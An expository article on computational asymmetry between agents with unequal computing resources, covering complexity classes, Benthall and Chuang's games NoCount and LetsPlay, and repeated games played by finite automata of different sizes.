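# Computational asymmetry between agents with unequal computing resources

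## What it means for one agent to have more computing power than another

Computational asymmetry is a difference in what agents can work out with the time, memory and machinery they have. It is distinct from information asymmetry, which is a difference in the facts or signals they have received. Benthall and Chuang (2012) proposed the term for economics in *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks*, by analogy with the older term "information asymmetry".

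Suppose two people receive the same encrypted file at noon, and each would profit from reading it within a day. Both know which cipher the sender used, but neither has the key, which is a string of 40 bits (zeros and ones). There are $2^{40}$ such strings, about 1.1 trillion, and anyone can try them in turn until the file becomes readable text. One person's computer tries a million keys a second and would need nearly 13 days to try them all. The other person's computer is a thousand times faster and would need 18 minutes.

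Both people hold the same facts, and those facts already determine what the file contains (assuming only one key gives readable text). The person with the slower computer lacks only a conclusion that follows from them. If the sender had told just one of them the key, that would have been information asymmetry. A better computer would help the slower person, but it wouldn't help if he were missing a fact about the world. He can also quickly test a key that a stranger offers him, whereas someone who lacks a fact must usually trust the informant or go and look.

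### Why the standard theory of games leaves no room for the gap

Game theorists describe a situation by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every position they might face, and a payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Defecting also guarantees a payoff of at least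 1, which is the player's security level, the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two people each show one face of a coin. The first wins one unit from the second if the faces match and loses one unit if they differ. A player who chooses a face by a fair toss gets 0 on average against any opponent. Both players therefore have a security level of 0, and the equilibrium is for both to toss.

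These definitions leave out the work of finding a good strategy. The standard theory assumes its players have what philosophers call logical omniscience, meaning that they know everything that follows from the facts they know. Under this assumption, two people who have learned the rules of chess would both know whether White can force a win. The two owners of the encrypted file would both know the key, so the faster computer would give its owner no advantage.

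The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces a remark from the 1960s by the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. To comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox, and suspected that it could not. Another statistician, I. J. Good, proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it, so that the bettor is uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This treats a lack of computation as if it were a lack of information. The rules of probability then apply again, but the bettor's uncertainty is now about another person's knowledge, and the model cannot represent a faster computer.

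*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000 and has a 40-digit binary combination. By the usual formula for the value of information, learning the first 20 digits of the combination is worth nothing, because it leaves every guess about the secret exactly as likely as before. Yet it cuts the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. A more powerful computer would also make the safe easier to open, and the usual formula gives that no value either.

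In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have, an approach he later named bounded rationality. He listed access to information and computational capacity as separate limits. The term now also covers much else, including psychological biases and limits on communication, and Aaronson points out that many of these have little to do with computational difficulty as such.

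### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Comparing two agents' computing power requires a measure of how hard a problem is. Computer scientists usually count steps on a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed program and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. They study how the count grows with the length $n$ of the input. An algorithm runs in $O(n^2)$ time if, for all sufficiently long inputs, it takes at most a fixed multiple of $n^2$ steps. The notation omits this multiple, called the constant factor.

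Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes $O(n^2)$ steps. Splitting an $n$-digit number into its prime factors takes a number of steps that grows roughly like $2^{n^{1/3}}$ with the fastest known method for ordinary computers. Multiplication of large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard to invert. Much of the cryptography on the internet has relied on this difference in difficulty. Aaronson gives a small example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can check in their heads whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, but most are stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1,591, though the two answers have the same content.

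A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm for it takes at most about $n^c$ steps for a fixed $c$. The class of such problems is P. The class NP holds the problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find one; Sudoku on ever larger grids is an example. PSPACE holds the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, whatever the time. It is at least as large as NP because a machine can use the same memory cell again and cannot do that with a moment of time. EXP, finally, allows exponential time. Each class contains the one before:

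$$\mathsf{P} \subseteq \mathsf{NP} \subseteq \mathsf{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathsf{EXP}$$

Nearly all specialists believe that the four differ, but they can prove only that the two ends do. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem also covers smaller gaps. For example, some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$. So an agent with enough extra time can certainly do things that another cannot. The claim that factoring is one of those things is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one.

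### Choices in defining the gap

The file example took time as the scarce resource. Memory can also be scarce, and the usual model of a player with limited memory is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as inputs arrive. An automaton with eight states can store at most three bits about the past. Randomness can be scarce too. A player of the coin game who has no coin and works out each choice by formula is safe only against opponents who lack the computing power to work out the formula. Cryptographers similarly rely on pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, though there are many plausible candidates. One can also limit the size of a circuit, meaning the number of elementary logic gates in a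 device built for inputs of one length. Circuit size doesn't include the work of designing the device, which may be great even for a small circuit.

Whether one agent has more computing power than another can depend on which resource is compared. *Question Answering and Cognitive Automata with Background Intelligence* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2016) compares human quiz players with Watson, the IBM computer that beat two of them at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and deliberately sets aside the difference in speed. It models the humans as finite automata that can put questions to a background Turing machine, and Watson as a Turing machine with a knowledge base and some learning memory that lasts from one question to the next. Each kind of model can reproduce the other's answers if suitably tuned, but the automaton may need a number of states exponential in the size of the machine's learning memory,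 because its fixed wiring must provide for everything that memory might come to hold. The two models are therefore equal in what they can answer in principle but can differ greatly in size. This result is about the models and leaves open whether a quiz player's brain is much like a hard-wired automaton. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest that the model may need changing on this point.

Restrictions on computing also differ in form. A hard limit rules out any strategy that needs more than a fixed amount of the resource. The alternative lowers the agent's payoff as it computes. Halpern and colleagues trace the first approach to the game theorist Abraham Neyman and the second to Ariel Rubinstein. Savage's bettor is an example of the second, since he could compute the digit of π but would be foolish to do so.

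A gap in computing power must also be defined relative to a task, and the task must be a family of questions rather than a single one. One of two programs, "print yes" or "print no", immediately gives the right answer to whether a particular number is prime. The difficulty is in knowing which program is right, and it appears only across the family. It also depends on which questions the family includes. Most people find it hard to decide whether a large number is composite, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can immediately tell that it is.

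An advantage on one family of problems carries over to all others if the agents differ only in how much they have of the same resource, since whoever has more can do everything the other does. But agents built differently may each do better on some problems. In an example from Aaronson, a person sees straight away that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one to a hole. The standard solving programs of 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

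### Where growth rates mislead

The remaining choice is whether to measure the gap by growth rate or at a fixed input size. Complexity theorists mostly work with growth rates, because whether a problem falls in P hardly depends on the type of machine. But a growth rate describes what happens as inputs get longer without limit, and agents face inputs of some particular length. Aaronson notes that perfect chess on the ordinary 8 × 8 board would take about $10^{60}$ steps. That is a constant, so by growth rate alone the game counts as easy for everyone. He also imagines a polynomial algorithm that takes $n^{10000}$ steps and an exponential one that takes $1.00000001^n$. On an input of length 1,000, the polynomial algorithm needs $10^{30000}$ steps and the exponential one needs about one. He defends the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth on the grounds that such algorithms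 seldom turn up in practice, which seems to be true, though he counts the reason among the open questions.

A thousandfold difference in speed is only a constant factor, and so it disappears from the notation altogether. What it is worth depends on the task. Suppose that the weaker agent can afford $10^{12}$ steps and the stronger $10^{15}$:

| Steps needed for input of size $n$ | Largest input, weaker agent | Largest input, stronger agent |
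|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | about 31,600,000 |
| $n^3$ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $2^n$ | 39 | 49 |

On a linear task, the stronger agent can handle a thousand times more data. On a task where the work doubles with each additional bit, it can handle only ten more bits. This ten-bit gain also determines the range of key lengths over which the two owners of the encrypted file differ. In a day, the slower computer can search every key of up to 36 bits, and the faster one every key of up to 46. If the key has 36 bits or fewer, both are sure to read the file in time, which fits Benthall and Chuang's observation that the gap has no effect in a game when both players can do the computation needed. If the key is much longer than 46 bits, neither has any real chance.

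Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much such a constant factor matters. The technologist Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size, so extra computing power brings ever smaller gains and a more intelligent machine would soon stall in designing its successors. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that two agents can face the same complexity limits and still achieve very different things.

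The limits on solving hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and agents can often do without those. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is hard, yet people have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the optimum. Specialised hardware and careful programming can also make computation several orders of magnitude faster, and an agent that needs more computers may be able to get them.

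The other part concerns how much an advantage helps the agent that has it. Chess ratings from 2016 imply that the best program of the time would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at his peak. If that is the program's chance of winning each game, ignoring draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Gwern thinks that in many contests, similarly, a slight edge at each step adds up or the winner takes everything.

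Naam's side can fairly answer that extra speed helps little on problems that are hard in the typical case and where a near miss is worth nothing. Encryption is designed to pose such a problem. A key with one wrong bit yields gibberish, and adding ten bits to the key cancels a thousandfold advantage in speed. Trying every 128-bit key would take the faster of the two computers about $10^{22}$ years and the slower about $10^{25}$, so the difference in speed doesn't affect either agent's payoff. Gwern would say that a capable adversary gets round the cipher instead of attacking it, and lists ways the US National Security Agency has done so, such as stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post. This is a sound point about power in general, but it doesn't make the cipher any easier to break by computing. For an agent whose only advantage is a machine a thousand times faster, that advantage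 is still equivalent to only ten bits of key.

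## Two games that differ only in the players' computing limits

Benthall and Chuang designed games to show how one player's computing power affects another's payoff, which the encrypted file example cannot show because the file's two owners never compete. In each game, the two players have the same rules, facts and payoffs, and differ only in which computer programs they may use. Benthall and Chuang knew of no earlier attempt to do this using complexity theory, although game theorists had studied players with unequal memories since the 1980s.

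### Games played by writing programs

Their tool, the Strategic Bayesian Network, extends the Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. A forecaster might draw an arrow from "rain" to "wet road" and attach a table giving the chance of a wet road with and without rain. In a Strategic Bayesian Network, only the chance nodes have such a table. Each strategic node belongs to a player, who decides how its value will depend on its inputs. Each payoff node turns the values of other nodes into a number, which is a payoff for one of the players.

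The players first study the whole diagram. Each player then writes a program for every strategic node they own, without seeing what the others write. The chance nodes then take their random values, the programs run on the inputs they receive, and the players collect their payoffs. Players cannot revise their programs once the inputs are known.

The diagram represents a player's computing power as the set of programs that player can choose from. One player might have every program that runs in constant time, meaning that the number of steps has a ceiling that doesn't rise with the length of the input. Another might have every program that runs in linear time. A player can't exceed these limits for any payoff. Benthall and Chuang sketch how to turn any such diagram into an ordinary game tree, so that best responses and Nash equilibria keep their usual definitions. They prefer the diagram because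 the tree needs a separate branch for each of the infinitely many programs a player might write. Other graphical languages for games serve other purposes. In the Networks of Influence Diagrams that Pfeffer presented, for instance, a node can hold one agent's model of how another thinks.

### Counting the ones in a random string

The first game, NoCount, has a single player. One chance node picks a length $n$, and a second picks a uniformly random string of $n$ bits. The player's program receives the string, and the player wins 1 if the program outputs the number of ones. Counting the ones takes linear time because the program has to read every bit, but the player may use only constant-time programs.

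The string's length comes from an exponential distribution with parameter $\lambda$, rounded up to a whole number. The average length before rounding is $1/\lambda$, so a string has about $1/(2\lambda)$ ones on average. Benthall and Chuang conjectured that the best constant-time program ignores the string and always answers $1/(2\lambda)$, rounded to the nearest whole number, but they left the question open.

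The conjecture is false, as a short calculation that isn't in their paper shows. Only an exact answer wins, so the best fixed guess is the most likely count, which need not be near the average. Write $q = e^{-\lambda}$. A string has length $n$ with probability $(1-q)q^{n-1}$, and a string of length $n$ contains exactly $s$ ones with probability $\binom{n}{s}/2^n$. Multiplying these and adding up over all lengths gives, for $s \geq 1$,

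$$P(s) = \frac{2(1-q)}{(2-q)^2}\left(\frac{q}{2-q}\right)^{s-1}$$

The fraction in the large brackets is less than 1, so every count above 1 is less likely than the one before it. A count of zero has probability $(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is also smaller than $P(1)$. The most likely count is therefore 1 for every value of $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, strings are about ten bits long on average and the conjecture gives a guess of 5. That guess wins 7.4 per cent of the time, whereas guessing 1 wins 15.9 per cent. The conjecture gives a guess of 1 only when $\lambda$ is between about one third and 1.

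TwoPlayerNoCount adds a second player, and both submit a program for the same string. If only one is right, it takes the whole prize. If both are right, they split it, and if neither is right, neither gets anything. Benthall and Chuang restrict one player to constant time and allow the other linear time. The linear-time player counts and is always right. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a constant-time player who always guesses 1 gets half the prize in 15.9 per cent of rounds, so its expected share is about 0.08 and the linear-time player's is about 0.92. The same guess would earn the constant-time player twice as much if it played alone.

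The gap can be smaller than this, because a constant-time program can still read the first $k$ bits of the string, for any fixed $k$. If the string ends within those bits, the program can count the ones exactly. If the string goes on, the unread part has the same distribution as a fresh string, since the exponential distribution is memoryless. The program's best guess is then one more than the number of ones it has read, which is right 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance of a string longer than $k$ bits is $e^{-0.1k}$, so the program wins with probability $1 - 0.841\,e^{-0.1k}$ overall.

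| Bits the weaker player reads | Chance that it is right | Weaker player's share | Stronger player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 88.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 99.4% | 0.497 | 0.503 |

A weaker player who reads 50 bits does almost as well as one who can read everything. Reading 51 bits is better still, and each further bit helps again, so the weaker player has no best program. Since the stronger player always does best by counting correctly, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Benthall and Chuang remark in passing that a length distribution with an undefined mean would suit NoCount better than the exponential. Very long strings would then be more common, and the weaker player would need a larger $k$ to get the same share. But under any distribution, the chance of a string longer than $k$ falls towards zero as $k$ grows, and the constant-time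 limit puts no cap on $k$. A penalty for each bit read, larger for one player than for the other, would at least give the weaker player a definite stopping point.

Benthall and Chuang call the asymmetry in this game trivial because the weaker player's only disadvantage is that it fails to use all of its input. They wanted a game in which both programs could read all of their input but one still could not work out what to do.

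### A game that both players can read in full

In this game, called LetsPlay, a chance node draws another game. It picks a whole number $n$ and fills an $n \times n$ table with payoffs from a normal distribution, rounded to some decimal place. Every size has some chance of being picked, and so does every possible table of that size. Each player's program receives the table and returns a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities for choosing each of the $n$ moves. The two moves are then drawn at random using these probabilities, and the table gives the payoffs.

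The tables all describe zero-sum games that are symmetric, meaning the players can swap places without changing the game. Rock, paper, scissors is a familiar example. Neither player can guarantee itself a profit, because the other could guarantee the same profit with the same strategy, and they cannot both win. The value of the game is therefore zero. *On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (2026) notes that, by symmetry, an optimal strategy for one player is also optimal for the other.

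Here is a small table of this kind. It is rock, paper, scissors with a double reward when rock beats scissors, plus a fourth move, feather, that loses to all the others. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Feather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feather | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time, rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, and never feather. Against an opponent who does this, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 on average, and feather earns −1.

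Benthall and Chuang give player A enough time to find an equilibrium strategy for every table, and call the program that does so $N$. They give player B less time than it takes to solve an easier problem, RESPONDER, which is finding any strategy that is a best response to some equilibrium strategy. (RESPONDER is no harder than A's problem because an equilibrium strategy is a best response to itself.) Benthall and Chuang require only that B's limit be smaller, at every size, than the time it takes to solve RESPONDER. This condition is slightly too weak, because half that time would satisfy it and still belong to the same complexity class. B's limit has to grow more slowly than the time it takes to solve RESPONDER.

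Now suppose that A uses $N$. For some tables, B's program may return the same strategy as $N$, and then both players expect 0. For others, it may return a different strategy that is still a best response to A's, as any mixture of rock, paper and scissors is in the small table. B again expects 0, because $N$'s strategy would earn 0 against A and no strategy can earn more than a best response. If B's strategy is not a best response, B expects to lose and A expects to gain the same amount. In the small table, a player who chose among the four moves at random would lose a quarter of a unit on average.

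B therefore never expects a profit from any table. B's program cannot solve RESPONDER in every case, so B expects a loss on at least one table, and that table has some chance of coming up. A's expected payoff over all of LetsPlay is the average over all tables, weighted by their probabilities, so it must be positive. The rules are the same for both players, so A's advantage comes entirely from the difference in their computing limits. Benthall and Chuang call this asymmetry substantive.

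### How small the advantage can be

The proof shows that A's advantage is above zero but not how large it is, as Benthall and Chuang acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they chose the players' limits artificially and did not show that $N$ is A's best program. Often $N$ isn't the best. If B always played rock in the small table, A could win one unit every time by playing paper, but $N$ would only break even. An equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it and profits from a few of the opponent's errors, but it isn't designed to exploit the others.

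The method that helps the weaker player in NoCount works here too. B can run $N$ on every table up to some fixed size and use a quick rule for larger ones. This changes only the constant in B's running time, so B stays in the same complexity class. B loses only on the larger tables, and if the sizes follow an exponential distribution, as Benthall and Chuang suggest, B can make the expected loss as small as it likes by raising the cut-off. They say that unbounded constants cast doubt on how far such results apply to real problems, and recommend limiting circuit size to address this.

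B can also settle for an approximate answer. Since the value of the game is zero, a strategy that guarantees within $\varepsilon$ of the value loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) presents a method that finds such a strategy with about $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ multiplications of the table by a list of numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a loss of 0.01 (with the payoffs scaled to a fixed range), $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ is about 60. Each multiplication takes around $n^2$ steps, about as many as reading the table, so B can keep its losses low if it has time to go over the table a modest number of times.

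LetsPlay's asymmetry may also be trivial. Reading an $n \times n$ table takes about $n^2$ steps. If RESPONDER takes no longer than that, B's limit must be too low to read the table, and LetsPlay has the same defect as the counting game. Benthall and Chuang point this out but leave it unresolved, because they knew of no theorem establishing how hard either problem is.

Later work narrows the range. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that to find an exact equilibrium, a player who can query the payoffs of all its moves against a chosen opposing strategy needs essentially as many queries as learning the whole table would take. An upper bound comes from linear programming, which means maximising a quantity under linear constraints, because A's problem is of this form. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from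 the Assignment Problem* (2024) recounts how George Dantzig reduced zero-sum games to linear programs in 1951, and linear programs to symmetric zero-sum games, though the second reduction had a gap that others later closed. *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (Cohen, Lee and Song, 2018) gives an algorithm for linear programs that takes about $n^{2.37}$ steps, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the accuracy required.

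For a fixed accuracy, any limit that lets B read the table but not solve it must lie between about $n^2$ and $n^{2.37}$. The upper figure is 13 times the lower one at $n = 1{,}000$ and about 166 times at a million. An exact solution can take longer, but still only polynomial time. LetsPlay therefore does not illustrate the kind of gap that protects an encrypted file. If both players could use any polynomial-time program, both could run $N$, even if one of them could also use exponential time.

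The gap may be larger if the scarce resource is time on a machine with many processors. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an equilibrium strategy is P-hard even in generic zero-sum games, those without coincidental ties. The task is therefore at least as hard as any problem in P, and theorists conjecture that such problems must be solved largely one step after another, however many processors are available. The task is easier for a player who knows the opponent's optimal strategy. That strategy shows which moves matter, and the player's own strategy must leave the opponent indifferent among the moves the opponent uses. These conditions form a set of linear equations, which many processors can solve quickly in parallel.

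Mattsson and colleagues apply this to an AI system that has more computing power than either a defender or an attacker and must give both the same advice. If the advice always lets the defender find her optimal strategy, then an attacker who can do everything she can, and can also solve the equations, can find his too. The result depends on the assumption that the adviser cannot tell the two apart, and it would fail if the defender had a secret key for decoding the advice.

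Benthall and Chuang conjecture that players with more computing power would still have an advantage if the random games were not symmetric, or not zero-sum. But without symmetry, it may be harder to tell what causes a difference in payoffs. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, describe games whose only equilibrium requires one player to randomise with exponentially more complex probabilities than the other. With the best known sampling methods, the two players then need very different amounts of memory. Even if both had identical computers, one could be at a disadvantage solely because of which side it played.

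### Other ways to compare players

Benthall has since said that the main problem he ran into was the lack of a good way to model relative computing capacity. The best tool he had was the growth-rate notation of complexity theory. He mentioned David Wolpert's work as a promising alternative. Wolpert (2005), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, assigns probabilities to the strategies that players might use, instead of predicting that they will play an equilibrium. In this approach, a number $\beta$ between zero and infinity describes how smart a player is. In the simplest version, the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to

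$$e^{\beta \times \text{expected payoff of the move}}$$

A player with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. If one of two moves is worth 1 and the other 0, a player with $\beta = 1$ picks the better move 73 per cent of the time, and a player with $\beta = 5$ picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of picking the better move approaches 100 per cent. Doubling all the payoffs changes the $\beta$ that fits a given pattern of play, so Wolpert also considers a measure that depends only on how a player's strategies rank. This measure is the share of alternative strategies that would have done worse than the one used.

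An observer can estimate such measures from how people actually play, and constant factors don't cause problems for them. But they measure how well a player chooses, not how much computing the choice took. A player who finds a good move through a lucky shortcut gets the same score as one who finds it by computing for a week.

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, keep the complexity classes but replace average payoffs with a stricter standard. A player has polynomial-time ability in an infinite family of games of increasing size if one polynomial-time program, given a description of the game and what the player has observed so far, wins every game in the family whatever the other players do. A program that handles only small cases doesn't qualify, so reading the first 50 bits would no longer help.

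They then construct games that a player can win with exponential time but, unless P equals NP, not always with polynomial time. Each game starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false". An opponent secretly picks one of the clauses. The player goes through the variables that might occur in it, declaring each true or false, and wins if a declaration makes the clause true. Because the pick is secret, the player can be sure of winning only if its declarations would satisfy every clause. With exponential time, it can try every combination of values until one works. A polynomial-time program that won every winnable game could be used to decide in polynomial time whether any given formula can be satisfied. That problem is among the hardest in NP, so P would equal NP.

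Dima and Jamroga state this hierarchy of abilities without conditions in their abstract, but their proof depends on P and NP being different. The theorem also compares what one player can do under two different computing limits, rather than setting two unequal players against each other. The opponent who picks the clause has no computing limit.

The other main result in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* concerns an intruder who prepares a new attack each time the defenders lengthen their keys. The paper models this with adaptive ability, which allows a different program for each game and counts only the time the program takes to run. Every formula that can be satisfied has a short program with a working combination of values already written into it. With that program, a player needs only polynomial time to win the same games that seemed to require exponential time. All the extra computation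 went into finding the program, so a weaker player who obtained it from someone else could play as well as a stronger one.

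## A player with limited memory against a stronger opponent

A player who obtains a good program from someone else still needs enough memory to run it. Game theorists have studied this limit mostly in repeated games, where two players play the same small game repeatedly and see each other's past moves. The usual model of limited memory is a finite automaton. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, credits Robert Aumann with the idea of using finite automata to distinguish simple strategies from complicated ones.

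### How an automaton plays

An automaton playing a repeated game uses two tables. One gives its move in each state, and the other gives its next state, which depends on its current state and the opponent's latest move. Two states are enough for a strategy that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma until the opponent defects and then defects forever. The automaton stays in the first state while the opponent cooperates and moves permanently to the second after a defection.

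The memory limit applies only to playing the game. Ben-Porath points out that a player may have unlimited abilities when choosing the limited automaton that will play for it. Each player's payoff is its average per round over an endless game, so losses over any finite number of rounds don't affect it.

In the coin game described earlier, which game theorists call matching pennies, suppose the weaker player wants the faces to differ and uses this machine:

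| State | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Heads | 2 |
| 2 | Heads | 3 |
| 3 | Tails | 4 |
| 4 | Tails | 2 |

A four-state machine can play heads once and then repeat heads, tails, tails forever, whatever its opponent does. Any machine with $m$ states that ignores its opponent's moves returns to an earlier state within $m$ rounds and then repeats the same loop. If two such machines produce different sequences, the sequences differ somewhere in the first $2m$ rounds. An opponent who knows only that such a machine has at most four states can therefore watch for eight rounds and win every round after that.

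A machine that reacts to its opponent is harder to predict. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, show that two $m$-state machines playing each other can produce many sequences with periods on the order of $m \log m$, whereas one machine alone can't exceed a period of $m$. But there are only finitely many machines of a given size. In matching pennies, there are about $10^{23}$ machines with ten states. An opponent with unlimited computing power could list them all, cross out those that conflict with the play so far, and play each round to beat the move that most of the remaining machines would make. Every lost round removes at least half the list, so this opponent would lose at most 76 rounds.

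No real computer could store that list. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, give a method that needs only polynomial time and a polynomial number of rounds. The player repeats a test sequence and uses the replies to guess which state the machine has reached. For each pattern of replies, the player builds a winning continuation one move at a time. If a continuation that used to win now loses, the same replies must have come from two different states. The player then adds the continuation to the test sequence, which distinguishes those two states from then on. A machine with $n$ states has only $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to distinguish, so the player extends the test sequence at most that many times. Once a winning continuation is long enough, it contains a cycle that the player can repeat forever. A player who doesn't know $n$ starts by assuming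 that it is 2 and doubles the guess whenever the method fails.

### How much larger the stronger machine must be

These opponents can keep records as long as they like. Ben-Porath asked what happens if the stronger player also has to use an automaton, only a larger one. Both players choose their machines before play begins, and they may choose at random. Let $V(G)$ be the value of a zero-sum game $G$ when the players play it once. Let $V(G_{n,Q(n)})$ be the value of the endlessly repeated game when one player's machine has $n$ states and the other's has $Q(n)$, which is at least $n$. Ben-Porath's main theorem is that

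$$\text{if } \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\ln Q(n)}{n} = 0, \quad \text{then } \lim_{n\to\infty} V(G_{n,Q(n)}) = V(G).$$

The condition holds for every polynomial. Even a machine with $n^{100}$ states gains nothing in the limit over one with $n$.

In the proof, the weaker player has a simple defence. In matching pennies, the player tosses a coin $n$ times before the game and builds a machine that plays the results in a loop. The stronger machine begins each pass through the loop in one of its $Q(n)$ states. For any given starting state, its moves depend only on the tosses it has already met in that pass, so it is guessing fair coins. Its chance of doing noticeably better than even is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$, where $c$ depends on the size of the advantage. The machine can carry information from earlier passes only in its current state, so adding up the chances for all the starting states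 bounds its overall chance of such an advantage. The total is at most a constant times $Q(n)e^{-cn}$, which tends to zero unless $Q(n)$ grows exponentially.

A person with a notebook would beat this defence by copying down the first pass through the loop. For a loop of 1,000 tosses, that takes 1,000 bits, but an automaton with 1,000 bits of memory has $2^{1000}$ states, one for each possible set of notes. The weaker machine has the same 1,000 bits built into its table of moves and only has to store its place in the loop, which takes ten bits. The threshold is therefore exponential only when memory is measured in states rather than bits, and an ordinary computer has enough memory to pass it.

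Ben-Porath also shows that a large enough machine does win. It can first identify its opponent and then switch to a set of states designed to beat it. If the weaker player has $k$ moves and a machine with $n$ states, and the stronger player has $h$ moves, his construction uses $n \cdot k^n \cdot n^{hn}$ states, or about $10^{24}$ against a ten-state machine in matching pennies. The larger machine holds its opponent to the best payoff that a player can guarantee with a single fixed move, which in matching pennies is −1, the same as losing every round.

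Later work lowered this number. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, place the threshold for matching pennies near $2^n$ states. A machine with about $2.001^n$ states can predict almost every move, and one with about $1.999^n$ does nearly as well. They leave open how the advantage grows between the size at which it vanishes and the size at which prediction is almost perfect. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proves that a single machine whose number of states is $2^n$ times a polynomial factor can beat every $n$-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine with far fewer than $2^n$ states can do this.

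### How the weaker player can come out ahead

Outside zero-sum games, a limit on memory can help. Suppose two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times. Defecting is best in the last round whatever has happened before, so nothing either player does in round 99 can affect round 100. Defecting is then best in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation becomes possible if the size of both players' automata is limited, even if the limit is very high. Roughly, an automaton with fewer than 100 states can't count the rounds while its opponent keeps cooperating, so it can't wait until the last round to defect.

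In Neyman's game, both players have limited memory and both gain from it. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) limits only one player. That player must use a connected automaton, meaning one that the opponent can steer from any state to any other by some series of moves. The opponent may use any strategy. Gilboa and Samet prove that the opponent has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton.

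In this strategy, the player learns how the machine works and then steers it through the cycle with the highest average payoff. Exploring may lower the player's payoff at first, but it ends, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. It also does no lasting harm, because the player can always return a connected machine to any state it has left.

Without connectedness, one early move can determine how a machine plays for the rest of the game. Suppose one machine opens the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating, then cooperates forever if its opponent also cooperated in that round and defects forever otherwise. A second machine reverses these responses. The unbounded player can get 4 a round from the first machine by cooperating once and then always defecting, and 4 a round from the second by always defecting. But it must make its first move before it knows which machine it faces, so no strategy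 is best against both. Fortnow and Whang call strategies like those of the two machines "vengeful". They prove a version of the theorem for all finite automata by adding a grace period, so that a strategy only has to be the best among those that make the same moves in the opening rounds.

The unbounded player's dominant strategy may take a very long time to work. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 41 states, the sequence can be 40 moves long, and for any strategy the opponent adopts, there is a sequence it won't play in the first $2^{40}$ rounds. At one round a second, that is about 35,000 years. The lock works because a machine in the prisoner's dilemma can reward or punish its opponent. In matching pennies, the machine can't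 withhold a reward, because an opponent that predicts its next move can always win the round.

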